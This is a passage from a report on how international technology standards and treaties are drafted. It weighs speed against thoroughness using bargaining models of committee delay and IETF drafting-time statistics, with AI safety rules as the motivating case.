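# Speed and thoroughness in drafting international technology standards: evidence from past negotiations and its bearing on AI safety rules

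## How international technology standards and treaties are drafted, and what speed and thoroughness mean

International rules for a technology are mainly technical standards and treaties. A technical standard is a document in which a specialist organisation sets out common specifications or practices, such as the protocol by which computers exchange data or the steps a company should follow to manage risks from its software. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Drafters of either must decide when to begin and how long to take. An early text lets everyone work to the same rule sooner, but its drafters know less about the technology and are more likely to make mistakes. If they wait, firms and governments may settle on their own practices, which are hard to change. Governments and standards bodies now face this choice over safety rules for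 artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the evidence on it comes from older technologies.

### Writing a standard

The best-known international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The members of ISO and IEC are national standards organisations, which send experts to the drafting committees. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites a list of roughly 550 standards bodies, ranging from these global organisations to small groups of firms that maintain a single design.

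Scholars disagree about how widely to use the word "standard". Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* keeps to the ISO and IEC definition, which is a document for common and repeated use that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from an important interest. The committee's chair judges whether consensus exists, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto.

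Procedures differ between bodies, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six stages common to all of them, beginning with a proposal. The joint rules of ISO/IEC (2026) are a good example because they set the length of almost every vote. In the table, "participating members" are the national organisations that have agreed to work actively in the relevant committee.

| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | Condition for moving on |
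|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national organisation or other authorised proposer asks for a new standard | 12 weeks, or 8 by decision of the chair | Two thirds of participating members voting agree, and at least four or five of them nominate experts |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a working draft | No fixed period | The group reaches consensus |
| Committee | Members comment on one or more committee drafts | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | The chair finds consensus |
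| Enquiry | All national organisations vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two thirds of participating members' votes are in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes are against |
| Approval | All national organisations vote on the final text | 6 weeks | Same as at enquiry, with no further technical changes |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks | None |

If a project has a single committee draft, the votes and comment periods after the proposal take 26 weeks in total. The whole project may take much longer. The central office automatically cancels it if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee has obtained the one extension it is allowed, of up to a year. Most of the time therefore goes into writing the text and settling objections, so shortening the ballots would save comparatively little.

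A committee in a hurry can also publish a lesser document. When a subject is still developing, it may issue a Technical Specification, which needs only a working draft and an eight-week vote. For an urgent market need there is the Publicly Available Specification, which passes by simple majority and lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into something else. (Fast-track approval, a shortened procedure for a text already written elsewhere, is another route.)

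The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols of the internet, lets anyone comment on its drafts. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, distinguishes two levels of maturity. A Proposed Standard must be stable and well reviewed, but usually nobody needs to have implemented it. To become an Internet Standard, it must spend at least six months at the lower level and have at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use. Much of the testing therefore happens through use after publication, whereas ISO and IEC do their main checks beforehand. Salz and Bradner acknowledge that testing and openness take time while fast-moving technology demands timely standards, and they call these "conflicting goals".

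### Making a treaty

Treaties pass through fewer formal drafts but need more consent at the end. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, authorised representatives negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes its form and content. At an international conference, adoption takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule by the same majority. Adoption does not bind any state. States normally sign the text and ratify it later, which gives each government time to obtain approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

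A treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met. These often include a fixed number of ratifications, and sometimes a waiting period or ratification by particular kinds of states. The treaty then binds only the states that have consented to it. These steps can take longer than the negotiation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains most of the rules just described, dates from 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980. Its 1986 companion, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations published the guide in 1999.

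Changing a treaty is laborious too. An amendment requires the same formalities as the original, and the consent of every party unless the treaty provides otherwise. Plain errors in the text are easier to fix. If the UN Secretary-General is the treaty's custodian, he can circulate a correction and put it into effect if nobody objects in time.

### Compatibility standards and safety standards

Whether people follow a standard depends a good deal on its purpose. A compatibility standard lets products work together, so each user gains by following it if others do. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of railway track, where a route with sections of different gauges is useless to trains. A safety standard is meant to limit harm to others, and a firm may have little private reason to follow it.

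Farrell and Simcoe model compatibility as a simple game between two firms that prefer different designs. If each firm uses its own design, each earns B. If both adopt the same design, each earns C, and the firm that preferred it earns an additional D. If C is larger than B, the other firm earns more by adopting its rival's design than by leaving, so it stays without enforcement. But the additional D gives both firms a reason to fight beforehand over which design is chosen, and formal models of delay start from that conflict.

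The incentives are different for safety standards. If a safeguard costs a manufacturer more than it brings in and mostly protects other people, the manufacturer does better without it whatever its rivals do, even if a committee has agreed on it. Roberts and Ziosi explain that such standards typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure behind them. A legislature may write the standard into law, or large customers may require their suppliers to be certified. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure by encouraging countries to base technical regulations on existing international standards, although the exceptions are broad.

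The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because many standards serve several purposes and a certificate that wins customers can make safety profitable. It still matters for AI, where Roberts and Ziosi see comparatively little demand for technical compatibility between companies' systems and considerable effort on standards for safety and ethics. Evidence about how quickly firms agree on a plug or a protocol applies only partly to such rules, since agreement on a safety standard does not settle who will make firms comply.

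### Three meanings of "fast"

People may call a rule fast because drafting started early, because drafting took little time, or because the rule became binding early. These can vary independently, so advice to "move quickly" is ambiguous unless the adviser says which one they mean.

The start date is the point in a technology's development and spread at which drafting begins. ISO and IEC let committees open preliminary work on technologies that are not yet mature enough for a timetable, but drop that work if no formal proposal follows within 24 months. Starting early may shorten the drafting because firms have not yet committed to rival designs. However, Farrell and Simcoe point out that companies have little incentive to contribute technology when they see no commercial opportunity, so very early standards rely heavily on universities and government laboratories.

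Drafting time runs from the first draft to the approved text, but official figures do not always measure this. The 36-month limit at ISO and IEC counts from the project's entry in the work programme and excludes time spent on tests between laboratories. A project could spend an extra year on such tests without adding to its official duration. The IETF sets no maximum time for resolving disputes because it considers genuine technical agreement worth waiting for.

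How long a rule takes to draft does not determine when it becomes binding. For a treaty, that depends on ratification, which can take years even if the text was written in a few months, although states may agree to apply it provisionally before then. A technical standard is voluntary when published and becomes compulsory only if a law or contract makes it so. A legislature can give a standard immediate force even if it took a decade to write. European harmonised standards, which help firms show that they comply with EU law, fall somewhere between voluntary and compulsory.

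### Thoroughness and rework

In this report, thoroughness means testing, outside review, breadth of participation and completeness. The procedures above include a measure for each of the first three: the IETF's two working implementations for testing, the twelve-week enquiry among all national organisations for outside review, and the minimum number of countries sending experts for participation. They include no measure for completeness, that is, whether the text settles the questions its users will need answered.

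Broad participation can make a standard less complete, even when the text is carefully reviewed. Farrell and Simcoe observe that when a broad committee reaches deadlock, its members sometimes agree on a partial standard, which fixes the parts on which they can compromise and leaves other options open for individual vendors. Treaty negotiators can do something similar with a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols.

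Rework is the correction, replacement or supplementing of a rule because the first text was wrong or incomplete. Its signs include published corrections, early new editions, withdrawal, and treaties that amend or supplement older ones, as the 1967 Protocol relating to the Status of Refugees supplements the 1951 convention. These signs are easy to count but need careful interpretation, because sound rules also change when circumstances change. ISO and IEC separate the two cases in their formal "corrections", which they issue only for an inadvertent error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use, never to update outdated information. Revisions and amendments, however, mix both kinds of change. A planned protocol under a framework convention is not a sign of failure, since its drafters intended it from the start.

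The October 1996 edition of the IETF's rules for making standards was already the third revision, and the index of the RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's documents, lists fifteen later documents that update it. One of them, from 2011, reduced the number of maturity levels for standards from three to two. The number of updates alone does not show whether the 1996 text was drafted carelessly or has simply been in use for a long time.

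Disuse is even harder to detect. People don't bother to correct a standard they ignore, so a standard with no corrections may be excellent or simply unused. Adoption figures would distinguish the two, but according to Roberts and Ziosi, no public datasets track who adopts which standards.

### Why timing is difficult

In 1980 David Collingridge wrote of controlling technology that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but by the time the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) notes that he thought the dilemma could be overcome and favoured arrangements that adapt to new evidence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem",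 the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The pacing problem is an argument for quicker procedures, but these do not resolve the Collingridge dilemma, because they do not supply knowledge that nobody yet has.

One reason standards become hard to change is the installed base, meaning the products and users already committed to a design. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Once typists had learned QWERTY and offices had bought the machines, anyone offering a different layout had to persuade people to retrain and replace their equipment, and each had little reason to switch alone. Economists call this lock-in. Paul David cited QWERTY as a case of a market settling on an inferior standard, while Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence and argued that markets typically find the best available technology when the gain exceeds the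 cost of switching. Whichever view is right, standards bodies have to accommodate the installed base. The IETF, for example, sometimes keeps an old standard in force alongside its replacement for the sake of existing users.

Farrell and Simcoe explain that the keyboard dispute is hard to resolve because a clean test would require early leads to be assigned at random among technologies of clearly different quality, which seldom happens. All the evidence on drafting speed has the same problem. It consists of economic models, statistics from standards bodies, case histories, comparisons of similar standards, the record of treaties and of recent AI rules, and interviews with people who write standards. Nobody observes the same standard drafted both quickly and slowly at the same time. Committees tend to take longer over complicated or contested subjects, and standards on those subjects may well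 need more correction afterwards however long the drafting takes. A simple comparison could therefore make slow drafting appear to cause errors when it had reduced them.

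## Economic models of delay in standards committees

Economists can use models to compare quick and slow drafting in a way that real standards do not allow. They imagine two firms with rival designs, let the firms settle at once or after years of argument, and calculate the value of each outcome. The results are exact but rest on strong simplifications. Nearly all of this work concerns compatibility standards, and most of it treats committee time as a dispute over whose design should win. Few of the models include time spent finding and correcting mistakes.

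### Committees compared with markets

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways for two firms with rival designs to settle on one. In the market, a firm commits irrevocably to a design and hopes its rival will follow. This is quick, but the firms may commit to different designs before either can react. In a committee, they talk before committing, which removes that danger, but each can hold out for its own proposal until the other gives in, a contest economists call a war of attrition.

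In Farrell and Saloner's model, a committee is slower than the market but more likely to produce a common standard. They found that the committee gives the better result overall, even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but may also launch a product unilaterally, does better still, plausibly because a launch can end a deadlock.

This ranking depends on the model's assumptions. Delaney and Driouchi (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards*, point out that earlier models ignored firms' uncertainty about how much a standard will earn them and their inability to fully recover the cost of adopting it. When a model includes both, a firm does best to launch alone if it expects more from leading than from conceding, and to negotiate otherwise. They find that neither committees nor markets are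 better in general. The 1988 result is better read as a description of the risks of each route than as proof that committees are worth the delay.

### Why the better proposal holds out longer

If the rival designs are equally good, a war of attrition has no benefit, and the firms would do better to toss a coin on the first day. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) asked what changes when one design is better and only its sponsor knows how good it is.

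Their model has two sponsors. Each knows the quality of its own proposal, written q, but not that of its rival's. The two cannot merge their designs or pay each other, so the contest ends when one concedes. The winner then receives W times the quality of the winning proposal, and the loser receives L times the same quality. Both shares are positive, since either standard is better than none, but W is larger. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as

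v = (W − L) / L

If the two firms divide the whole value of the standard 60 to 40, v is 0.5. If they divide it 75 to 25, v is 2.

A sponsor that holds out and wins receives a share of its own proposal, while one that concedes receives a share of its rival's. A better proposal therefore raises a sponsor's gain from waiting without changing its reward for conceding. In equilibrium, the sponsor of the weaker proposal concedes first and the committee adopts the better one. Neither sponsor has to describe its proposal truthfully, because its willingness to wait reveals the quality, a kind of sorting that economists call "screening".

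The length of the wait follows from comparing the cost and benefit of holding out a moment longer. Take a sponsor of quality q that has reached the time at which it plans to concede. Let G(q) be the average quality of a rival proposal that is at least as good as q, and let r be the discount rate, at which a payoff loses value by arriving later. Each extra unit of time costs the sponsor r × L × G(q), because it postpones the loser's share. Waiting brings a benefit only if the rival concedes at that very moment. Both firms follow the same plan, so a rival conceding then must also have quality q, and the sponsor gains (W − L) × q. Cost and benefit must balance:

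r × L × G(q) = (rate at which the rival concedes) × (W − L) × q

Dividing both sides by L and rearranging gives

rate at which the rival concedes = r × G(q) / (v × q)

If v doubles, each firm concedes at half the rate and the expected delay doubles. When v is close to zero, the committee picks the better design almost at once.

In the model, making delay more expensive hurries a committee but does not reduce the total loss from delay. Doubling r makes firms concede twice as fast, but each month of delay then costs twice as much. Farrell and Simcoe also doubt that more frequent meetings would help much, since firms need time to show that they are willing to wait. According to the 1994 annual report they cite, the IEC had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 per cent, while the preparatory and technical stages took about as long as before. That fits the model, but the pattern would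 be the same if those stages were slow only because technical work takes time.

### A worked example

Whether screening is worth the delay depends on how much proposals differ in quality. Farrell and Simcoe illustrate this with the Pareto distribution, in which most proposals are mediocre and a few are excellent. The lowest possible quality is 1, and the chance that a proposal is better than x is 1 / x^(a+1). The smaller a is, the more widely proposals differ.

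With a = 1, the chance of exceeding x is 1 / x². Average quality is then 2, and proposals at least as good as x have an average quality of 2x. An immediate random choice between the two proposals is therefore worth 2 on average. (All values here are the quality of the adopted standard, reduced for delay. Multiplying by W + L gives the two firms' joint payoff.)

Now suppose that someone could pick the better proposal without any delay. The chance that both proposals exceed x is 1 / x⁴, so the worse one has an average quality of 4/3. The two qualities add up to 4 on average, so the better one averages 4 − 4/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67. Perfect screening without delay would therefore raise average quality by two thirds of a unit compared with a coin toss.

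To find the value of holding out, the delay has to come in. Farrell and Simcoe show that when a sponsor of quality m concedes, the share of value that has survived the wait is (K(m) / μ)^v. Here μ is the average quality of all proposals, and K(m) is G(m) multiplied by the chance that a proposal is at least as good as m. For a = 1:

- μ = 2 and K(m) = 2m × 1/m² = 2/m, so the surviving share is (1/m)^v.
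- The winner's proposal is at least as good as m, so its average quality is 2m.
- The discounted value is 2m × (1/m)^v = 2m^(1−v).

The loser's quality m varies from case to case, with density 4/m⁵. Integrating 8m^(−4−v) from m = 1 to infinity gives the average over all cases, 8 / (3 + v). The table uses this formula and also gives the average wait, v / (4r), at a discount rate r of 10 per cent a year.

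| Vested interest v | Division between winner and loser | Average wait | Value of holding out | Value of an immediate coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 to 40 | 1.25 years | 2.29 | 2 |
| 1 | 67 to 33 | 2.5 years | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 75 to 25 | 5 years | 1.60 | 2 |

When vested interest is weak, holding out achieves a little under half of the possible gain from screening. When v is 2, the committee still always adopts the better design, but so late that the firms would have been better off choosing blindly at the start.

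By the same calculation, for any a, holding out is worth 2(a + 1) / (2a + 1 + av) times as much as the coin toss. This ratio is greater than 1 only if a × v is below 1, the condition that Farrell and Simcoe report. When proposals are more alike, sorting them brings less benefit. With a = 4, holding out is worthwhile only if v is below 0.25.

The model may overstate how well committees perform. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that a firm may be patient for reasons unrelated to the quality of its proposal. Small firms are often keener than large ones to have any standard at all, so a long contest may favour large firms. Screening can also fail when the two proposals tend to be good or bad together. If they are always equal in quality, the delay remains but cannot select a better one. With more than two proposals, agreement takes longer on average, because each sponsor waits as long as before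 and all but one must concede.

### Tie-breakers and deadlines

A committee can take a middle course between tossing a coin immediately and waiting for as long as it takes. Farrell and Simcoe add a neutral participant who does not know which proposal is better and can only decide when to stop the contest and pick at random. They show that, for many common distributions, there is a single best moment to stop, which comes when the sponsors no longer reveal enough about quality to justify further delay.

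With the Pareto distribution, unusually, the best moment to intervene is either immediately or never, depending on whether a × v is above or below 1. The benefit of a tie-breaker is easier to see if quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The same formulas then give 0.50 for an immediate coin toss. With v = 2, holding out to the end gives 0.46, but the value rises to 0.55 if the neutral participant lets the contest run and then intervenes. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the best time to do so is after about ten months. With v = 0.5, it is after about 17 months, and intervening raises the value only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.60. Intervention is therefore more valuable, and should come earlier, when vested interest is strong.

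In the model, a sponsor with a poor proposal concedes before the coin toss, even though waiting would give it an even chance of winning. Any rival still holding out when the toss is due probably has a much better design, and the loser's share of a good standard is worth more than the winner's share of a bad one. With v = 2, sponsors whose quality is below 0.2 concede before the toss. In 64 per cent of cases both sponsors are above that level, and the standard is chosen by coin toss.

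Few organisations would openly choose a standard at random. Farrell and Simcoe warn that doing so could discourage firms from adopting the result, and that a formal rule for random choice might attract poor proposals. They suggest giving neutral members a tie-breaking vote instead. A supermajority rule can have this effect, because it may let uncommitted members settle the matter over one sponsor's objection. A government agency that will choose a standard if the industry has not agreed by a set date could play the same role, as could a customer large enough to start adoption by itself.

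In this model, a quicker decision strengthens the incentive to develop good proposals. A firm benefits from improving its design only if the design wins, and delay reduces the value of winning. Farrell and Simcoe find that an immediate random choice gives a stronger incentive than an uninterrupted contest, and that a well-timed intervention falls between the two. Reducing vested interest can also strengthen the incentive. In the Pareto example with a = 1, their formula for the incentive gives 0.25 when the firms divide the value 75 to 25, and about 0.27 when they divide it 60 to 40, even though the winner's share is smaller.

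*Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) is mainly about the choice of deadline, and its first example is two firms trying to agree on a common standard. Each firm sponsors a design of either high or low quality and gets an extra private benefit if its own design wins. The firms would agree if they knew that exactly one design was good, but each would still prefer its own if it knew that both were poor. Both firms pay a steady cost until they settle, and if they reach the deadline without agreeing, a coin toss picks the standard.

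In this model a deadline can be too short. If little time remains, a firm with a poor design has no reason to concede, so both firms hold out to the end and the delay only hurts them. With somewhat more time, firms with poor designs start to concede, and every month without a concession makes it more likely that the rival's design is the good one. Near the deadline, firms with poor designs may stop conceding for a while and then give in at the last moment, which Damiano and colleagues call stalling. Extending the deadline then only postpones agreement. Or they may stop conceding altogether, and in that case an extension helps because it allows more time for concessions before the deadlock begins.

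When the initial conflict is moderate, the best deadline is the shortest one that still leads firms with poor designs to concede by the end. If firms with poor designs already think their rival's design is probably good, they can settle immediately. If they are nearly certain that both designs are poor, the benefit of any delay is unlikely to justify the wait, and an immediate coin toss is best.

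These results depend on a credible deadline that ends in a decision. A rule that cancels a project after a fixed period, like the 36-month limit at ISO and IEC, instead leaves the committee with no standard. Farrell and Simcoe observe that unless participants can commit themselves to that bad outcome, they can start again with what they learned the first time. Organisations that cannot make a long delay credible may still be able to use short ones. Damiano, Li and Suen (2021), in *Optimal delay in committees*, found that a limited delay after each disagreement can improve decisions, with members alternating between making the largest possible concession and making none.

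### Proposals that improve while the committee waits

In the models described so far, the designs stay the same throughout the dispute, which is hard to reconcile with what engineers do in committees. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) allows the technology to improve. In each round, every member pays a cost to take part and produces a new version of its design, which it keeps only if it is better than the last. The member with the best design then makes the others an offer, which may include concessions such as a technical compromise or a promise to license patents cheaply. If everyone accepts, the design becomes the standard. Otherwise, another round begins.

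Some delay is efficient in this model, since the next round may produce a better design. The committee should stop once the expected improvement no longer justifies another round. Simcoe shows that members stop at the right point if nobody cares whose design wins, or if the winner can compensate the losers without waste. Otherwise, they continue for too long.

A small example shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose two firms have a design worth 10 to each of them, plus 4 to its sponsor. They could spend one more round improving it, after which they would certainly settle. That round would cost each firm 1, raise the common value to 10.5, and give each firm an equal chance of winning.

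- Together the firms get 24 by agreeing now and 23 by waiting, so they should agree.
- The losing firm gets 10 now but can expect 10.5 + 2 − 1 = 11.5 by waiting, so it refuses unless it receives at least 1.5 in compensation.
- The sponsor gets 14 now and can also expect 11.5 by waiting, so it would give up as much as 2.5 to settle.

If concessions pass from one firm to the other without loss, the firms agree immediately. If only half of what the sponsor gives up reaches the other firm, the sponsor would have to give up 3, so it refuses and they keep negotiating. Without the sponsor's extra 4, the losing firm would compare 10 now with 9.5 later and accept without compensation.

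In practice, concessions are often costly. Standards bodies discourage firms from paying rivals outright to agree, partly because consumers are seldom present and competition authorities might object. Farrell and Simcoe add that such payments could lead firms to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them.

In Simcoe's model, members who wait too long at least adopt a better design, because delay raises the quality they insist on. He cautions that this may not hold if the concessions are awkward compromises in the design itself. A slow standard might then be no better than a quick one. His model also differs from Farrell and Simcoe's on the effect of committee size. As a committee grows, each member has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to hold out, and the stopping point approaches the efficient one. Simcoe tested his main predictions on IETF records from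 1993 to 2003, but these did not include the effect of committee size.

The voting rule also affects how long a group keeps learning. *Collective Sampling* (2023) models players who pay for information before choosing together. They learn too little if any one of them can end the search, and possibly too much if everyone must agree to end it. A body that works by consensus is closer to the second case, so it is more likely to delay too long than to decide too early.

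### Starting early, and other remedies

Farrell (1996) had already concluded, in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, that the war of attrition can be too slow. The paper discusses several remedies: changes to patent policy and voting rules, early starts, and the use of options. Voting rules can provide the tie-breakers described above, while the other remedies mostly work by giving firms less to fight over.

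Patent policy is the most direct way to lower v. If members must disclose relevant patents and license them on reasonable terms, the winner earns less, so W falls, and the loser pays less in licensing fees, so L probably rises.

An early start also reduces vested interest, because firms have fewer customers and less specialised knowledge to protect. Farrell and Simcoe compare starting early to leaving for work just before the rush hour, when a small delay in setting out causes a larger delay in arriving. But firms that start early also know less about which design is good. In the Pareto example, if waiting for the market to develop would raise v to 2, the eventual contest would be worth 1.6, less than the 2 from even a completely uninformed early choice. If v would reach only 0.5, the later contest would be worth 2.29 and the early choice would be a mistake. The case for an early start therefore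 depends on how quickly vested interests grow compared with knowledge.

A committee can find it easier to agree when its members do not yet know who will benefit. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, models two factions that must both approve a project. If it goes ahead, each pays a cost c, but only one receives a benefit of 1, and at first neither knows which. News revealing the winner may arrive at any time, after which the losing faction blocks the project for good. If c is 0.3, approval is possible only while each faction has at least a 30 per cent chance of benefiting.

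One faction gains by waiting for news before it approves a project, because the news may show that the project would help only the other faction. Ginzburg shows that the factions together never learn too little and often learn too much, and that a deadline that forces an earlier vote is often best. His examples are railways, environmental regulation and lobbying for drug patents, but the reasoning applies fairly naturally to companies that cannot yet tell whose products a standard will favour.

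In Ginzburg's model, over a wide range of cases, a project is more likely to pass if it costs everyone more, because the higher cost forces an earlier decision. Easy agreement is therefore not evidence of a good rule. Ginzburg contrasts his result with a 2010 model by Strulovici, in which committees stop experimenting too early. Voters in Strulovici's model can learn only by trying the risky alternative, whereas in Ginzburg's they learn by delaying a decision. Similarly, experts can assess some standards on paper, but others have faults that appear only in use, and a committee will not discover those faults by delaying adoption.

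The last of Farrell's remedies, allowing options within a standard, leaves the standard incomplete. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of the V.42 modem standard, whose drafters ended a deadlock by including both competing protocols. Committees can agree on such a standard sooner, but two products that follow it may not work together without a converter. If users pay most of the cost of converters while manufacturers share the cost of delay, manufacturers will tend to choose incomplete standards too often.

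### An illustrative break-even rule

These models describe how a committee chooses between designs. They do not cover rework. A simple calculation can put its cost beside the cost of delay. It is only an illustration, and none of the papers above derives it. Issue the rule early if

months saved × monthly cost of having no rule > added chance of a serious flaw × cost of rework

Suppose that issuing a rule early saves 24 months and that each month without a rule causes a loss of 1 unit, so issuing early avoids a loss of 24 units. Suppose also that it raises the chance of a serious flaw by 30 percentage points, for instance from 20 to 50 per cent. The two options break even when correcting the flaw costs 24 / 0.30 = 80 units. Waiting is therefore better only if the correction costs more than the loss from 80 months without a rule.

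Only the risk added by haste counts, because slow drafting produces flaws too. If haste adds 10 points of risk instead of 30, the break-even cost of rework rises to 240 units. If the added risk stays at 30 points but each month without a rule costs only a quarter of a unit, as it might while few people use the technology, the break-even cost falls to 20. The cost of rework should include the harm done before anyone notices the flaw and the expense of changing products already in use. It is lower for a body that can amend its text easily.

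The harm from each month of delay is hard to estimate for a safety standard, partly because the people at risk may have no part in the decision. Farrell and Simcoe judge each procedure by what the competing sponsors receive. They recognise that outsiders may want a different balance between speed and quality, and that active members are biased against early standardisation because they pay for the meetings. For compatibility standards, outsiders and members at least share an interest in having some standard. But a manufacturer may lose nothing when its product injures a third party, so a committee of manufacturers could estimate that having no safety rule does almost no harm when it actually does a lot.

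A more basic difficulty is that the calculation leaves out irreversible damage, because it measures the harm from a flaw by the cost of repairing it. If a flawed rule allowed a fatal accident, or led firms to abandon a better safeguard that they could not later restore, rework would not undo the loss. Having no rule for 24 months can also cause irreversible harm, so this omission does not automatically favour delay. Multiplying a probability by a repair bill can badly understate the stakes of both moving quickly and waiting.

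The model also omits enforcement. Simcoe chose compatibility standards partly because they are self-enforcing, so he could study disputes over which standard to choose without also considering how to monitor compliance. A safety rule prevents harm only to the extent that firms obey it. If firms comply only enough to prevent half of the harm during the 24 months, the early rule prevents 12 units instead of 24, and the break-even cost of rework falls from 80 to 40.

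## Statistical studies of how long standards take

The bargaining models predict that committees take longer when their members have more to gain from winning. Testing this requires dated drafts from real committees, including drafts that never became standards. The IETF publicly archives such drafts and the emails in which engineers argued over them, and several groups of researchers have used these records to study drafting time.

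An IETF standard starts as a draft in a working group, a committee that anyone may join. The authors post new versions until they give up or the group agrees to publish the text. Published documents are called RFCs, short for "Requests for Comments". Some RFCs are standards, while others, labelled informational or experimental, describe an idea or offer guidance without the IETF's endorsement.

### Commercial interest and delay

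Simcoe studied 2,601 drafts first submitted to 249 IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003, counting the days from each draft's first version to its last revision. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average, those that the IETF published without endorsement took 595, and those that expired unpublished took 487. The average for standards rose from 490 days for drafts submitted in 1993 to 1,002 for those submitted in 2001, then fell to 703 for those submitted in 2003.

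The IETF changed from a mainly academic and government network into a forum where companies had products at stake. People from the private sector made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001. Simcoe estimated the commercial share of each working group from the addresses on its mailing list, and called the result the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Companies may join the groups that handle the most complicated technology, so a simple comparison of commercial and academic groups could be misleading. Simcoe therefore used the unendorsed documents as a comparison group, a method economists call difference-in-differences. These documents go through the same review, often in the same working group, so a difficult subject or a slow chair should delay them about as much as it delays standards. But companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to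 follow. If commercial participation delays standards more than it delays these documents, the difference probably reflects conflict.

In Simcoe's main estimate, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 4.5 more days for standards and 3.3 fewer days for the comparison documents, a difference of 7.8 days. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, so he concludes that commercialisation delayed a typical standard by roughly eight months.

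Much of that figure comes from the comparison group. For standards alone, 30 points at 4.5 days each make 135 days, or about four and a half months. The higher estimate assumes that standards would have become quicker, as the other documents did, if companies had had nothing to fight over. Simcoe's alternative models all show a delay, but it ranges from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

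The method's main weakness is that drafts can switch track, and the archives do not record a draft's intended type until shortly before publication. If authors respond to strong opposition by giving up on endorsement, some of the most contested drafts end up in the group that is supposed to be free of conflict. One proposal, for finding the names of computers on a local network, went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before the IETF published it as an informational document. Such switches would make the estimate too low. It could instead be too high if authors keep contested drafts on the standards track because they especially value endorsement.

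To deal with this, Simcoe counted the capitalised words, such as MUST and SHOULD, that IETF authors use to state formal requirements in the first version of each draft. These words suggest that the authors originally intended to write a standard. When he used the counts to predict each draft's track, the estimate rose to 12.3 days per point, but with a wide margin of error. He concludes that his main result, if anything, understates the effect. The correction would fail if drafts with many formal requirements take longer for some other reason, such as being more detailed.

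Two further results fit the bargaining explanation. The gap between standards and comparison documents was about five months wider when an author came from a university or non-profit. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to offer in a compromise because they cannot trade patent licences or support a rival's proposal in another committee. The effect of commercial participation varied with the technology, from about zero to nearly 12 days per point. It was largest for applications and the protocols just beneath them, where companies were launching new products. The basic protocols of the internet were in place before most companies arrived.

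Simcoe's findings give some support to the argument for starting early, before firms have much to protect. The evidence is indirect because Simcoe did not compare early and late attempts to standardise the same technology.

### The slowdown after 2001

IETF drafting continued to slow down after Simcoe's data end. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, examined all 8,711 RFCs published up to the end of 2020. Detailed drafting records were available for 5,707 of them, going back to 2001. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020, or from about 15 months to more than three years. (Simcoe's count stops at the last revision, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.)

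Commercial conflict is unlikely to explain most of this increase. Companies already supplied more than 80 per cent of participants by 2001, which left room for a rise of less than 20 percentage points. At 7.8 days per point, that would add less than 156 days, while the median rose by 701. Conflict could account for more if its effect per point grew, and Simcoe found signs of such growth in the earlier period.

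McQuistin and colleagues looked for other explanations in the documents themselves. RFCs had not become longer, but they cited more earlier documents, and the number of formal requirements per page rose until about 2010. By 2020, more than 30 per cent of RFCs updated or replaced an existing one, so their authors had to fit new text to old. None of these characteristics was strongly correlated with drafting time. The number of drafts was strongly correlated with it, so the extra time seems to have gone into rewriting and not only into waiting.

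RFC authors also corresponded with more people over time. In 2000, only 5.5 per cent of them exchanged emails with more than 25 others during the year, but by 2015 almost a quarter did. McQuistin and colleagues think this wider discussion may explain the longer drafting times. The longer drafting times could equally have caused the wider discussion, since a draft that stays open for three years gives more people a chance to comment.

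A smaller study, Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, traced 20 RFCs through each stage and found an average of three years and four months from first draft to publication. The working group accounted for two years and ten months of this, while wider review and final editing took three to four months each. The averages are rough because the sample was small, but even without final editing, the typical document would still have taken about three years.

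Delays at ISO and IEC may differ from those at the IETF, because ISO and IEC's national members vote on a fixed timetable and the IETF has no such ballots. Still, the IETF figures suggest that a standards body can become much slower without changing the basic steps of its procedure.

### Broad teams and abandoned proposals

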